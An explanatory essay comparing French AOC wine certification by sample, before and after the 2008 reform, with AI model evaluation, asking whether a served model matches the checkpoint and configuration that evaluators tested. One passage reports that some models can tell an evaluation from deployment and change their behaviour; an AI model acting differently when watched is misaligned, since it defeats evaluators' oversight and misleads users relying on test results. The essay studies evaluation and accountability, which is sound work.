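# Whether the product matches the tested sample in AOC wine certification and AI deployment

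## What a test of a sample says about the product

Certification by sample means testing part of a product, or an early copy of it, and applying the result to everything sold under the same name. The result is useful to a buyer only if the product sold matches the sample tested, and the test alone cannot show that it does.

French wine law and AI evaluation both use tests of a sample to judge a product. Until a reform in 2008, a French grower who wanted to sell wine under a protected place name such as Côtes de Bourg first needed a certificate. An agent drew a sample in the cellar, often from a tank, then a laboratory analysed it and a panel tasted it. The grower then bottled the wine, which reached buyers months or years later with the place name on the label. Similarly, an AI company's staff or outside evaluators test a model for skill and dangerous behaviour before release. The company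 publishes the results and opens the model to the public under a name. Users send their questions to the model offered under that name and have no direct access to what the evaluators tested.

### Wine under an appellation

The place name on the wine is an appellation d'origine contrôlée (AOC), a French legal status for a product made in a defined area under set rules. Its European counterpart is the protected designation of origin (PDO). The Institut national de l'origine et de la qualité (INAO, 2024), a public establishment under the agriculture ministry, describes a PDO as a product whose every production step takes place in a precisely delimited area, using recognised know-how, from which it gets its character. The AOC is the national stage before European registration, and according to INAO's *Appellation d'origine protégée / contrôlée (PDO / AOC)*, only wines may keep the AOC label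 afterwards. Producers define their appellation's rules in a specification, and an independent body approved by INAO checks that they follow it.

An appellation is meant to certify a wine's taste as well as its origin, and documents can show where the grapes grew but not how the wine tastes. *The "Appellation d'Origine Contrôlée" label*, an essay on the doctrine behind the system, uses "typicity" for the characteristics that a place, its vines and its traditions give a product and that no other site can reproduce. On this view, a wine of the right origin but poor quality does not deserve the name, so tasters need to judge a sample.

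Inspectors can't taste all of the wine, so they work lot by lot. Quali-Bordeaux's *Plan d'inspection de l'AOC Côtes de Bourg* (2024), the inspection plan for one Bordeaux appellation, defines a lot as a set of sales units (tanks, bottles, boxes) of a wine produced, aged or bottled in practically identical circumstances. Within that definition, the producer or bottler being inspected decides where one lot ends and the next begins, and therefore which wine a single tasting covers.

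### A model and the service around it

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains that they determine the model's behaviour by setting how important each part of an input is. Training changes the weights continually, and developers save copies as they go. Each copy is a checkpoint, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines as a snapshot of the parameters at a specific point in training or fine-tuning. Evaluators test one or more checkpoints.

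Users of a hosted service use more than a model checkpoint. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and examined over 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found that the distinction between "model" and "system" varies from text to text. They propose that a model consists of trained parameters and an architecture, and that a system consists of the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes a similar distinction and gives content filters as an example of something outside the model.

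The widest term is the deployed configuration: everything that shapes a served answer. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, count among its parts:

- the weights
- the system prompt, which is a standing instruction from the provider that accompanies the user's text
- components that fetch documents, and other tools
- classifiers and filters that block misuse
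- the settings, software and hardware that run the model, and the routing that decides where a request goes.

An evaluation may test a model or a system, before or after deployment, according to the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Two results under one product name can therefore describe different things, such as a checkpoint without its filters and the complete service. Sun and colleagues give a regulatory example of confusion between model and system. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to train GPT-3.5, the model behind it. The service resumed after OpenAI added disclosures to it, but the disputed data may have remained embedded in the model.

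### Three questions, and the quality of the test

A certificate can be accurate about the sample and still leave three questions open:

- Did the sample represent the whole?
- Did the whole stay unchanged after the test?
- Is what reaches the buyer that same thing?

Quali-Bordeaux samples unbottled wine from one container, chosen at random from the lot. The grower must already have blended the wine and moved it to a tank or shipping container, and inspectors don't sample from ageing barrels. If the lot fills six tanks, five go untasted, and the verdict applies to those five only to the extent that they hold the same wine as the sampled tank.

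Copies of a weights file are identical, so whether a tested model represents the product depends on which checkpoint and configuration were tested. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic states that it ran the evaluations on the final released snapshot, but some of the figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores across several internal snapshots, including variants without safeguards. Publishing the highest score is cautious, and for some decisions that score is more useful than the released model's own, but it is not a measurement of the released model.

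It is easier to keep a wine unchanged after testing than an AI system. When Quali-Bordeaux samples an unbottled lot, it puts seals on every container, and the wine may not leave before the result is in. A grower who has to treat the wine in the meantime must call the inspectors, who take the seals off and put them back. An AI provider, however, can rewrite a system prompt or retune a filter without changing the model's public name. Abraham and Bucknall call such a change a "silent update" if it materially affects users' experience and the provider does not disclose it.

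Even if the tested tank stays sealed and unchanged, a bottler could put the same label on wine from another tank. INAO's *Dispositions de contrôle communes à l'ensemble des Appellations d'Origine Viticoles* (2026), the common inspection rules in force since 1 October 2026, set separate checks for bottling, including the keeping of representative samples. The rules define traceability as the ability to retrace a product's path through all stages of production. Cellar and bottling records document much of that path, but they are reliable only if their entries are accurate.

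The label on a hosted model is the name that a user types into a request. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a study of companies that host openly released models, warns that a shared name does not prove that two hosts run the same checkpoint. A host may store the weights at lower precision, train them further, add safety layers, alter prompts or route requests to a related variant. A company can also keep the evaluated model unchanged but send some users to a different one. Abraham and Bucknall examined the practices of nine model developers and found that none published information that would let an outsider confirm that the served model is the one in the safety documents.

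Whether the product matches the tested sample is a separate question from whether the test was any good. Tasters can miss a fault. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) argues that benchmarks, the standard question sets for comparing models, often give only a narrow view of how a system behaves in real use. The press release for the International AI Safety Report, carried by AAP as *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, says that some models can now distinguish an evaluation from deployment and alter their behaviour accordingly. Such a model may act differently on the market even though its weights, prompt and filters are the same ones the evaluators tested. In that case, the test failed to draw out the behaviour, and the remedy is a better test. Proving that the served model is the evaluated one would confirm which product the result applies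 to, but the result would still be misleading.

### Stable references and bound claims

Ristea and Mavroudis define the link between a test and a product precisely. Let i be an identifier, such as a name or a version number, and let s be a configuration. A resolution r maps the identifier to the configuration, so that r(i) = s. If an identifier doesn't map to any configuration, r(i) = ⊥.

The same name may lead to different things depending on who uses it, when and where. They therefore write r(i; c) for the result at one observation c. A context C is the range of observations over which somebody wants to rely on the name: a time window, a jurisdiction, a population of users or some combination. The identifier is stable over C when

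r(i; c) = s for every c in C,

with the same s throughout. They abbreviate this as stable(r, i, C). A claim about the system named i, for use in C, is bound when

stable(r, i, C) and r(i) ≠ ⊥.

The added condition is necessary because, without it, a name that never leads to anything would count as perfectly stable. A claim that fails either condition is unbound.

On this account, the statement "model M has property P" contains two assertions. The substantive one is that somebody evaluated a configuration and found P. The referential one is that other uses of the name M, within C, refer to that configuration. An unbound claim may be true of the configuration the evaluators tested, but a later reader cannot tell from the name which configuration that was.

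For a wine label, the identifier i is the wording, such as an estate, Côtes de Bourg and a vintage. The configuration s is the wine, and r is the path from the label back through the bottling records to the tank. Suppose the estate bottles one blend in spring and a different one in autumn under the same label, and a panel approved the spring wine. If the context C includes every bottle with that label, i resolves to two wines and the panel's verdict is unbound. Adding a lot number to the identifier and narrowing C to the bottles that carry it makes the verdict bound, provided the bottler filled all of them with the wine the panel tasted. The appellation name alone covers the wines of many producers, and no one expects it to identify a single wine.

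For a model, let i be "deepseek-chat", the name under which the Chinese developer DeepSeek offers a model to programmers. Abraham and Bucknall found that the name had stayed available since May 2024 while the model behind it changed across ten documented releases in nineteen months. Over those nineteen months r(i; c) takes several values, and an evaluation from the first weeks is unbound. Between two releases the name might be stable, if the prompt, filters and routing also stay the same. Abraham and Bucknall distinguish a family identifier such as "GPT-5", which denotes a product line, from a snapshot identifier, which denotes one fixed version. A snapshot identifier serves roughly the same purpose as a lot number, though measurements by Ristea and Mavroudis suggest that even dated names do not fix the whole configuration.

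The definitions don't settle how much difference counts. The formal condition demands the same configuration every time, yet Ristea and Mavroudis call a resolution unstable only when a name leads to more than one "materially different" configuration. A replacement server, or another year in the bottle, breaks stability on the strict reading but perhaps not on the looser one. French inspectors face the same vagueness in the phrase "practically identical circumstances". *CertClaim* (2026), which proposes a method for checking services that write code, makes the authorised deployments part of the claim. The auditor then tests whether at least one of them explains all the evidence. This seems better because it forces the parties to say beforehand which changes they will tolerate.

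Under the formula, stability is a fact about the provider's machines. A provider that never changes anything meets the condition even if no outsider can check, and its users may be unable to tell it from a provider that makes small changes every week. But Ristea and Mavroudis also describe an unbound claim as one whose configuration no later party can reliably recover, which makes stability partly a matter of what people can find out. This second reading matters more to a buyer. One source of evidence is a log, and *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends records that tie the approved version or configuration to a specific deployment, with its time and place. An outsider who relies on such a record still has to trust whoever keeps it.

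### Wine runs out and weights do not

Tasting uses up wine, so when Quali-Bordeaux samples a bottled lot, it marks at least four bottles and leaves two of them with the operator in case of an appeal. An operator who no longer has those two bottles loses the right to appeal, because the second examination can use only them.

Wine also changes in storage. Under the pre-reform *Décret n° 2001-1163 du 7 décembre 2001*, a certificate for wine not yet bottled or sold could expire after a set time. Quali-Bordeaux now waits at least a month after bottling before samples of bottled wine are tasted. A verdict therefore applies to the wine as it was when tasted, even if every bottle comes from the right tank.

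Unlike wine, a model's weights are not used up by testing and do not change with age. A retained copy also contains all of the weights, whereas a retained bottle is a small part of a lot. If developers sold only weight files, a buyer could settle most questions about whether the product matches the tested model by comparing the two files.

Most users, though, buy answers from a service that the provider assembles for each request. Routing software picks a machine and perhaps a variant of the model. Other software adds the system prompt and any fetched documents, runs the weights at some numerical precision and filters the result. The next request may be handled differently. Wine is already blended and bottled when it is sold, and a buyer can have a laboratory compare the bottle with one the producer kept back, but the user of a hosted model has only the answer. A stored copy of the evaluated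 weights can help in a dispute about that answer only if someone can show that those weights produced it, in a configuration that the evaluation covered.

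## How AOC wines were approved before 2008

### How tasting became compulsory

The AOC began as a set of rules about where and how growers made their wine. Under a law of 1919, a French grower could usually claim a place name just by declaring it. Many growers claimed one during the glut of the early 1930s, because wines with an appellation were exempt from compulsory distillation and other state measures on ordinary wine. Senator Jean Francou (1973) recalls in *Rapport sur le projet de loi relatif aux appellations d'origine* that the volume of appellation wine rose from about 5 million hectolitres to 16 million in 1934. A decree-law of 30 July 1935 then created the AOC, with binding rules on growing area, grape varieties, yields, minimum alcohol and winemaking. INAO and the committee that preceded it drew up these rules and inspected vineyards and cellars.

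Compulsory tasting spread one appellation at a time. Reboul (2017), in *En verre et contre tout*, an article on the history of INAO's tasting glass, dates the first compulsory analysis and tasting before sale to 1946, for Pineau des Charentes. Lirac followed in 1947, Entre-deux-Mers in 1953 and Saint-Émilion in 1954. Humbert (2011), in *L'INAO, de ses origines à la fin des années 1960*, also places tasting among the questions INAO took up after 1945. By the late 1960s, INAO was preparing to extend tasting to every appellation and wanted a standard glass for it. Each region had its own glass or silver cup, and the cups showed a wine's colour well but did little to concentrate its aromas.

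European law was also moving towards systematic testing. Regulation 817/70, which Francou reprints, required producers of quality wine from a specified region to submit it to a laboratory analysis and to an examination of its colour, clarity, smell and taste. Member states could rely on spot checks until the Council of the European Communities decided how to apply the examinations systematically. In October 1973, Francou wrote that AOC wines still did not generally go through yearly analysis and tasting. Wines in the category below, the *vins délimités de qualité supérieure*, already did.

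A decree of 19 October 1974 made both examinations a condition of the appellation. According to the agriculture minister's reply to Gilbert Millet's parliamentary question of August 1988 (*Question écrite n° 1810*), a wine could pass, be adjourned by the panel, or fail for good if its faults could not be corrected. In *Freeing AOC wines from organoleptic profiling* (2007), the Loire winemaker Patrick Baudouin dates compulsory tasting to 1967. A decree of November 1967 did regulate the marketing of AOC wines, but Francou's description of practice in 1973 makes 1974 the better date for a general requirement.

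### The procedure from 2001

A decree and an order, both dated 7 December 2001 and published in the Journal officiel de la République française, replaced the 1974 rules for still wines. The decree barred any wine from circulating under an AOC without an INAO certificate, the *certificat d'agrément*. INAO was responsible for the examinations, but one approved body per appellation organised them, and that body could be the growers' own association. The order, *Arrêté du 7 décembre 2001 relatif aux examens analytique et organoleptique* (2001), set out the detailed steps. Each appellation added internal rules on matters such as maximum lot size.

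The grower applied to INAO, stating the appellation, the volume of wine and where it was stored. The application included a copy of the harvest declaration and a payment. INAO did not accept applications from growers who had broken a production rule of the appellation.

**Sampling.** An agent employed or authorised by INAO then visited the cellar. A grower who obstructed the visit could not get approval for that harvest. The grower provided a plan of the cellar and a list of the lots, with the number and volume of each container. The agent recorded which containers the samples came from, and both signed the sheet.

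Sampling took place in a single visit and had to cover all the wine of the same category, colour and type that might earn the certificate. This made it harder for a producer to put forward only the best tanks. The wine had to be ready for sale. If some of it needed more time, the producer could have that part analysed immediately and tasted later, from a new sample. The agent left a control sample with the producer at each sampling.

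**Analysis.** A laboratory measured at least four things:

- volatile acidity, which rises as wine turns towards vinegar
- alcohol
- total sulphur dioxide, the usual preservative
- glucose and fructose, the sugars left after fermentation.

For wines with more than 9 grams of these sugars per litre, the laboratory also had to measure dry extract, which is what remains after the water and alcohol are removed. An appellation's internal rules could require other measurements, and the tasters could ask for further analysis before giving a verdict.

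**Tasting.** The tasters did not know whose wine they were tasting. INAO made the samples anonymous when they arrived, though an approved body with suitable certification could do the physical work. A panel had at least three members from at least two of the wine trades, which included growers, merchants, brokers, oenologists and sommeliers. The president of the growers' association, the president and staff of the approved body and INAO's own agents could not be tasters. The panel decided by majority and had to give a reason for an unfavourable opinion. On a three-member panel, two growers from the appellation could therefore decide the result.

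A grower whose wine failed had one month to ask for a second examination. For unbottled wine, agents took new samples lot by lot. If the failed lot had filled several containers, the grower had to present a smaller lot, which made it possible to separate a poor tank from sound ones.

**Regional commission.** If the wine failed on taste again, the grower had another month to appeal to a regional commission of at least five tasters, one of whom represented the appellation. The tasters judged either fresh samples or a control sample that the approved body had kept from the second session. INAO then had fifteen days to notify the grower of the decision. It also reported final approvals and refusals to customs and the fraud office (the finance ministry's consumer protection service).

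### Between the certificate and the bottle

The certificate applied to a volume of wine, which might still be in tanks. The procedure ended with INAO's decision, and neither the decree nor the order provided for another sample at bottling.

For example, a grower receives a certificate for 300 hectolitres in three tanks, enough for 40,000 standard bottles. The grower bottles the first tank in March and ages the second in barrels for another year. They blend the third with an approved lot from the previous harvest, then filter the blend and add sulphur dioxide before bottling it. All of this wine has passed a tasting and the grower has not cheated, but no panel has tasted the aged wine or the blend as customers will drink them.

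The rules narrowed the gap in some cases. A wine that was ready for sale when the agent sampled it should have needed little further work. Appellations could also set an expiry date for certificates. For *vins primeurs*, the young wines sold within weeks of the harvest, a certificate for unbottled wine expired automatically on 31 December of the harvest year, or sooner if the grower presented the wine for the ordinary appellation, which required a new analysis and tasting. Test results for a very young wine were evidently not expected to stay valid for long.

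To guard against deliberate substitution, the order also required growers to prove the movements of the wine in their cellars at every stage of the approval procedure, and INAO rejected applications without that proof. Such records can reveal missing or surplus wine, but they are much less likely to reveal a swap between two tanks of the same volume, because the totals still balance.

The other safeguard was a laboratory check. When an agent came to sample new wine, INAO could also ask for samples of unbottled wine in the same cellar that already had a certificate, for the same appellation or another. A grower with a poor new wine might offer the agent some of this approved wine instead, or blend the two. If the analysis showed either, INAO refused the certificate for the whole volume concerned.

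This check protected the sample when the agent drew it. It was optional and applied only to wine in bulk, so it could not show what the grower later bottled. It also depended on how much the laboratory measured. Two genuine wines from neighbouring plots can have similar alcohol, acidity, sulphur dioxide and sugar, and the same wine can contain more sulphur dioxide after bottling than before. The four compulsory measurements were suited to finding wine that broke the rules, but would often have been too few to identify a particular wine.

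The control sample left with the producer could have allowed a better check, in which an inspector bought a bottle from the same lot in a shop and had a laboratory compare the two. But the order did not provide for this comparison, and the producer, who had the most to lose from it, held the sample.

### Checks on wine already approved

Approved wine could still lose its appellation. The minister's reply to Millet describes how this could happen in 1988, under the earlier decree. A grower could give up the appellation simply by filing a declaration with the tax authorities. Once the wine was in the trade, the fraud office or a merchant could start the process of removing the appellation, but only if analysis or tasting showed that the wine had deteriorated. Inspectors who found fraud or forbidden treatments, at any stage from grower to shop, could have the appellation removed from all the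 wine affected.

Inspectors tested for deterioration by checking whether the wine still had the colour, clarity and flavour normal for its region. They did not need to find out which wine the panel had tasted, so a sound, typical wine would have passed even if it came from a different tank from the one the panel had sampled.

In *Question écrite n° 39134*, a minister's January 2005 reply to Marc Le Fur gives some figures for the years after the 2001 reform. In the 2002–03 season, 109,694 samples went through analysis and tasting. INAO followed 659 businesses during winemaking and carried out 85 checks on special rules for ageing. The fraud office, working separately, visited 3,586 businesses in 2003 and made 5,892 checks on appellation wines, which led to 322 reminders of the rules, 70 corrections to cellar registers and 61 downgrades to table wine.

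Some AOC wine was therefore checked after approval, even before 2008. But the checks were few compared with the number of samples tasted, and they did not routinely compare bottles with approved samples. The 61 downgrades amount to about 1% of the fraud office's checks. This figure doesn't show how often bottles differed from their approved samples, because the reply doesn't include the reasons for the downgrades or how inspectors chose the businesses they visited.

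### Rejection rates and the Decanter testimony

Very few wines failed. Mercer's *One in three AC wines not up to scratch*, in the British wine magazine Decanter, cites figures from the consumer group UFC-Que Choisir that 99% of applicants gained AOC status in 2005. Kevany's *Bordeaux adopts new quality control system*, also in Decanter, quotes Jean-Christophe Mau of Château Brown, in Pessac-Léognan, as saying that the old system rejected only one or two per cent of wines. Neither article specifies whether its figure refers to the first tasting or to the outcome after appeals.

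Many people in the trade thought the panels were too lenient, though a low failure rate could also mean that the wine was good, and growers had reason to hold back wine they expected to fail. Charles Blagden, a wine merchant in Provence, told Mercer that having local producers on the panels was "a bit of a joke". Baudouin went further, arguing in *Freeing AOC wines from organoleptic profiling* that no jury could be impartial. He cited Jean Branas, who had written by 1974 that tasting was too arbitrary to separate AOC wines from other wines.

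UFC-Que Choisir's best-known claim is that up to one in three AOC wines did not deserve the name. The claim came from a survey of wine professionals, although The Independent reported it as one in three bottles being substandard. The survey is evidence of what the trade thought of AOC wine, but not of whether bottles matched their samples.

Tony Ballu, the director of Clos Fourtet in Saint-Émilion, welcomed the new inspection system and told Kevany that the old one had carried a constant risk, because the samples were "not necessarily what was in the bottle". The article is undated but probably dates from 2008, since it describes the new system as introduced "this month" and its inspector, Quali-Bordeaux, as appointed "last June".

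Kevany also writes that producers sent in the samples under the old system, which is hard to reconcile with the 2001 order's requirement that an agent draw them. INAO could authorise outside agents, and the growers' association could organise the tastings, so a Bordeaux grower may have seen sampling as something the profession did for itself. Some growers may actually have delivered their own bottles, contrary to the order or under the rules before 2001. Neither the order nor the article shows what usually happened.

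The article is imprecise on other points too. It calls INAO the profession's own wine association, but INAO was a public institute with representatives of the trade among its members. It also says that the old system tested only the wine, but according to the reply to Le Fur, INAO monitored 40,468 hectares of vines, about 8% of the appellation vineyard, in 2002–03. The order is the safer source for how agents were supposed to take samples. Kevany's sentence is best treated as a journalist's summary of practice, which may or may not be right.

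Ballu's remark remains useful because it comes from someone who had to put wine through the system. The risk Ballu described existed whoever drew the sample, since an agent could fill the sample bottles correctly and the grower could still bottle something else. But Ballu did not name a wine, an estate or a year in which this had happened. The minister's figures do not count such cases, and UFC-Que Choisir did not look for them in its survey, so this evidence cannot show whether the problem was common or rare.

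To measure how often the wine sold differed from the sample tasted, somebody would have had to buy bottles at random, trace each one to its lot and compare it with a sample kept from the tasting. Critics of the agrément mostly wanted stricter or more independent tasting, which would not have measured this.

The government had already begun to replace the system when UFC-Que Choisir's criticism appeared in September 2007. An agricultural law of January 2006 set out the principles, and an ordinance of 7 December 2006 reorganised the inspection of appellations. In February 2007 the minister told Robert Lecou that the ordinance set conditions for approving inspection bodies and a timetable for the change (*Question écrite n° 112258*). In Bordeaux, Quali-Bordeaux took over for about 90% of growers. It began with random checks before bottling, according to Kevany, and its current plan for Côtes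 de Bourg also covers wine already in bottle.

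## How bottled AOC wine is checked now

### Approving producers instead of wines

Since 2008, the French authorities have approved the businesses that make AOC wine instead of approving each wine, as they did under the old agrément. An approved business can usually sell a wine without waiting for anyone to taste it. Inspectors choose some lots for testing and take many of their samples from finished bottles.

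The first inspection plans date from the summer of 2008. Quali-Bordeaux's *Plan d'inspection ODG Syndicat viticole de Bourg, Côtes de Bourg et Bourgeais* (2014) dates the original plan for Côtes de Bourg to 30 June and the approval of the inspection body to 1 July. The version history in Certipaq's *Plan de contrôle Côtes du Rhône et Côtes du Rhône Villages* (2021) shows that the southern Rhône's inspectors drew up their plan in the same week of June, but added checks on bottled wine only in a version that INAO approved in December 2011. The certificate therefore ended in 2008, but at least one large region began checking bottles later.

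Under the common rules that INAO has applied since 1 October 2026, anyone who grows the grapes or makes, ages or bottles the wine is an "operator" and needs approval for that activity. Applicants describe their premises and equipment, and commit to following the appellation's specification, checking their own work, and accepting and paying for inspections. In Côtes de Bourg, inspectors first approve a bottler based on documents, then visit the site within twelve months.

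After approval, operators keep records of their own checks, the growers' association inspects its members, and an outside body inspects everyone. Site inspections are separate from tasting checks and much less frequent. In Côtes de Bourg, the association visits at least 6% of its member bottlers each year, and the outside body, Quali-Bordeaux, visits at least 4% of all bottlers. If Quali-Bordeaux kept to that minimum and chose evenly, it would visit each bottler once in 25 years.

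### The national rules on bottling

INAO's common rules include several checks relevant to whether a bottle matches its records. Bottlers must keep a register of what they did to the wine, laboratory reports made before or after bottling, and representative samples of the lots they bottle. Inspectors check visually that the samples are there, but the rule on retained samples does not require anyone to open them.

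Inspectors also examine stock accounts and traceability documents, and carry out at least one traceability test. This is the closest the common rules come to checking the wine's identity. Because it relies on paperwork and markings, it can show that a lot's records connect from cellar to bottle, but not that the bottle contains the wine they describe.

The rules then provide for two tests of the product, a laboratory analysis and a tasting by a panel. The laboratory measures alcohol, sugars, total acidity, volatile acidity and total sulphur dioxide, plus carbon dioxide for sparkling wines and anything else the specification requires. INAO leaves the frequency of both tests to each appellation's plan, so a testing rate from one appellation does not apply to French wine as a whole.

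The outside body has some freedom in choosing whom to test. INAO's *Recueil des orientations du Conseil des agréments et contrôles* (2026), a collection of guidance for inspection plans, suggests that a third of checks could be random, a third based on earlier results and a third aimed at operators at particular risk. It rules out choosing every check by risk, and accepts that this split will not suit sectors with few operators. Random checks are useful because even an operator with a good record may be tested.

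As a further protection, INAO's rules make outside inspections unannounced by default, with at most 14 days' notice in exceptional cases. The Côtes de Bourg plan of June 2024 is less strict, requiring at least 10% of outside inspections to be unannounced.

### A bottling in Côtes de Bourg

An estate that bottles a red Côtes de Bourg declares the bottling to Quali-Bordeaux and attaches an analysis of the wine's alcohol, sugars, acidity, sulphur dioxide and malic acid (the sharp acid that most red wines lose in a second fermentation). The estate must also report any change to the date or volume. Businesses that bottle continuously can apply for lighter reporting if the specification allows it.

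The estate then keeps at least four standard bottles from the lot. For smaller bottles it keeps three litres in total, and for larger ones at least two bottles. It holds them until a sampler visits, for up to twelve months. After twelve months the lot can no longer be chosen for a check.

If Quali-Bordeaux selects the lot, its sampler marks at least four bottles with a tamper-proof device. The sampler can take them from the bottling line, from stock or, as a last resort, from the bottles the estate kept back. It makes sense to use the kept-back bottles last, because an estate that knows which bottles the inspectors may ask for could fill them with better wine. Doing the same with a whole stack of pallets would be much harder. The sampler still relies on the declaration or the bottling register to identify which lot the bottles came from.

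Five people taste the wine without knowing whose it is. Quali-Bordeaux picks them from a list of people the growers' association has trained, and assesses them during the season. The list has three groups: technicians, current or retired producers, and users such as restaurateurs and informed consumers. The panel must include producers and at least one other group. Staff pour wine from an unusual bottle into a plain one, and add dummy samples if there are too few wines to keep their makers anonymous.

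Each taster looks for faults and judges whether the wine has the character of the appellation. The possible votes are "acceptable", "acceptable with reservations" and "not acceptable". Quali-Bordeaux combines them as follows:

- With at least three votes for "acceptable", the lot passes.
- With at least four votes for "not acceptable", the lot fails.
- Any other combination means that the lot is acceptable with reservations.

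A bottled lot that fails loses the appellation, and inspectors check documents to confirm that the operator has downgraded it. A lot with reservations keeps the appellation, but the operator receives a warning. The threshold for failure is high, since a wine that three out of five tasters reject will still go on sale as Côtes de Bourg.

Quali-Bordeaux also has a laboratory analyse at least 10% of the lots it samples. The laboratory measures the same quantities that the operator declared.

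### How grades set the number of checks

The plan ties the number of tastings to an operator's past results. Each operator starts with 12 points for each product, meaning a particular appellation, colour and type of wine. The operator gains one point for an acceptable lot, up to 12, and loses two for a lot with reservations and four for a failed lot. Quali-Bordeaux introduced a grading system based on product checks in the 2014 version of the plan.

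Operators with 9 to 12 points are in grade A. They get one check if they do up to four bottlings a year, and two if they do five to eight. For nine or more bottlings, the minimum number of checks is the square root of the number of bottlings, rounded up. For operators in grade B (6 to 8 points), Quali-Bordeaux checks every lot after bottling. For those in grade C (5 points or fewer), it checks every lot before bottling or shipment.

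A grade A operator with 16 bottlings therefore gets four checks. If one of the 16 lots is bad and Quali-Bordeaux chooses at random, the chance that it samples the bad lot is 4/16, or 25%.

The panel must then reject it. Assume that each taster has a 0.7 probability of voting "not acceptable" and that the tasters judge independently. The 0.7 is an assumption for illustration, and the plan gives no error rates for its tasters. The chance that at least four of the five reject the wine is

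5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.528,

or about 53%. Multiplied by the 25% chance of sampling, this gives about 13%. The table applies the same assumption to other numbers of bottlings.

| Bottlings in a year | Minimum checks at grade A | Chance of sampling one bad lot | Chance of sampling and rejecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 53% |
| 4 | 1 | 25% | 13% |
| 5 | 2 | 40% | 21% |
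| 16 | 4 | 25% | 13% |
| 36 | 6 | 17% | 9% |
| 100 | 10 | 10% | 5% |

The result depends heavily on how likely each taster is to reject the bad wine. If that chance were 0.9, the overall figure for 16 bottlings would rise to 23%. At 0.5 it would fall to about 5%. It is also doubtful that the tasters vote independently, because they have had the same training and work from the same list of faults. If they always voted alike, a sampled bad lot would fail 70% of the time instead of 53%.

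A wine that isn't rejected outright can still receive reservations, which also flag a problem. If the tasters who don't reject a sampled bad lot all find it acceptable, the lot has a 31% chance of ending up with reservations and a 16% chance of passing. The operator with 16 bottlings then has about a 21% chance of receiving at least a warning.

The system is better at finding operators with repeated problems than at finding a single bad lot. If four of the 16 lots were bad, four random checks would include at least one of them 73% of the time and lead to at least one rejection about 45% of the time.

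An operator with 12 points drops to 8, which is grade B, after one rejection or two lots with reservations, and Quali-Bordeaux then checks every bottling. A second rejection would leave the operator with 4 points, in grade C. But a single acceptable lot brings an operator from 8 points back to 9, which is grade A, so the period of full checking can be short. It may still cover several lots, because Quali-Bordeaux waits at least a month after bottling before tasting, and the operator's grade depends on the points held on the day of each declaration.

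### Wine tested before bottling

Grade C operators must give at least 15 working days' notice before they bottle or ship. Quali-Bordeaux samples the wine in the tank, has the sample tasted within ten working days and keeps the lot under seal until the result arrives. If the panel has reservations, the operator must keep the lot for another check. If the second result is the same, the lot loses its appellation.

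Bulk exports go through the same procedure, whatever the operator's grade. Quali-Bordeaux checks every lot that leaves France unbottled, but the minimum for bulk sales within the country is 2%. The buyer declares a domestic purchase 5 to 15 working days before collecting the wine. If Quali-Bordeaux doesn't announce a check within two working days of the declaration, the wine can move.

The seals keep bad wine from reaching customers while the tasters decide, but they come off when the result arrives. After that, the plan schedules bottle sampling only for grades A and B, so a grade C operator could pass the tasting and then bottle a different wine, much as under the agrément. The operator would still have to declare the bottling and keep four bottles, which could be examined if anyone became suspicious.

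Sampling after bottling avoids that problem because the panel tastes wine from the lot that customers buy. But some of the lot may already be gone by the time of the tasting, since the plan provides for sealing tanks but not bottled stock. If the wine has been sold and its appellation can no longer be withdrawn, INAO's rules for appellations under certification require the certifier to apply another measure, such as a warning, an extra check or a suspension of the operator's approval.

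The plan does not sample bottles from the worst operators, probably because grade C exists to keep faulty wine off the market, and a tasting before bottling does this best. An inspector worried about substitution would want both a sealed tank before bottling and a few bottles from stock afterwards.

### Other appellations

In the Rhône, the number of checks depends on volume rather than the number of bottlings. Under Certipaq's *Plan de contrôle des AOC Côtes du Rhône* (2024), an operator with up to 1,000 hectolitres gets one tasting check a year for each appellation. It gets two above 1,000 hectolitres, three above 5,000 and four above 10,000, with a further check for every 25,000 hectolitres beyond the first 25,000. One check can therefore cover about 133,000 standard bottles if an operator sells all of its 1,000 hectolitres in bottle.

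For unbottled wine, Quali-Bordeaux draws its sample from one container in Côtes de Bourg, while Certipaq's agent in the Rhône mixes equal amounts from containers that together hold at least 20% of the lot. Certipaq's agent also leaves one control bottle with the operator and takes another away. The bottle taken away is better evidence in a dispute because the producer has had no chance to replace it.

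Châteauneuf-du-Pape, in the same region, has a simpler minimum. Certipaq's *Plan de contrôle de l'AOC Châteauneuf-du-Pape* (2024) requires at least one tasting check per operator each year, whatever the operator's volume. Like the Côtes du Rhône plan, it requires laboratory analysis of 10% of sampled lots and checks on all bulk exports.

The time limits differ too. The earlier Rhône plan, which Certipaq replaced in March 2024, required bottlers to keep six bottles for at least two months. If no notice of a check arrived in that time, inspectors could no longer test the wine. Côtes de Bourg allows inspectors up to twelve months, so they are more likely to find a fault that develops in the bottle.

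### Acceptable wine and the same wine

According to INAO's guidance, the purpose of tasting is to decide whether a product is acceptable within the "family" of its appellation. Many different wines belong to one family, so tasting a bottled wine does not establish that it is the same wine somebody sampled earlier.

If a bottler replaced an estate's wine with a sound Côtes de Bourg from a neighbouring cellar, five honest and skilled tasters would probably pass it. They would be right to, because they are not asked to compare it with the estate's wine. The growers' association may provide reference samples at the session, but the plan does not call for an earlier sample of the same lot.

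The rules on downgrading show that the panel sorts wine into categories. A producer whose wine loses a narrow appellation can apply within two months for a more general one. If the wine passes the check for that appellation, it can be sold under the new name. A Côtes du Rhône Villages that fails can therefore become a Côtes du Rhône without any change to the wine.

This matters less to most buyers than it did before 2008. Under the agrément, the buyer had to trust that the bottle in the shop matched the tank the panel tasted. Now, when inspectors take bottles from stock, the panel tastes part of what is on sale, and the buyer only has to assume that the rest of the lot is like the four bottles. If inspectors did not sample the lot, the buyer depends on the operator's record and the deterrent effect of random checks.

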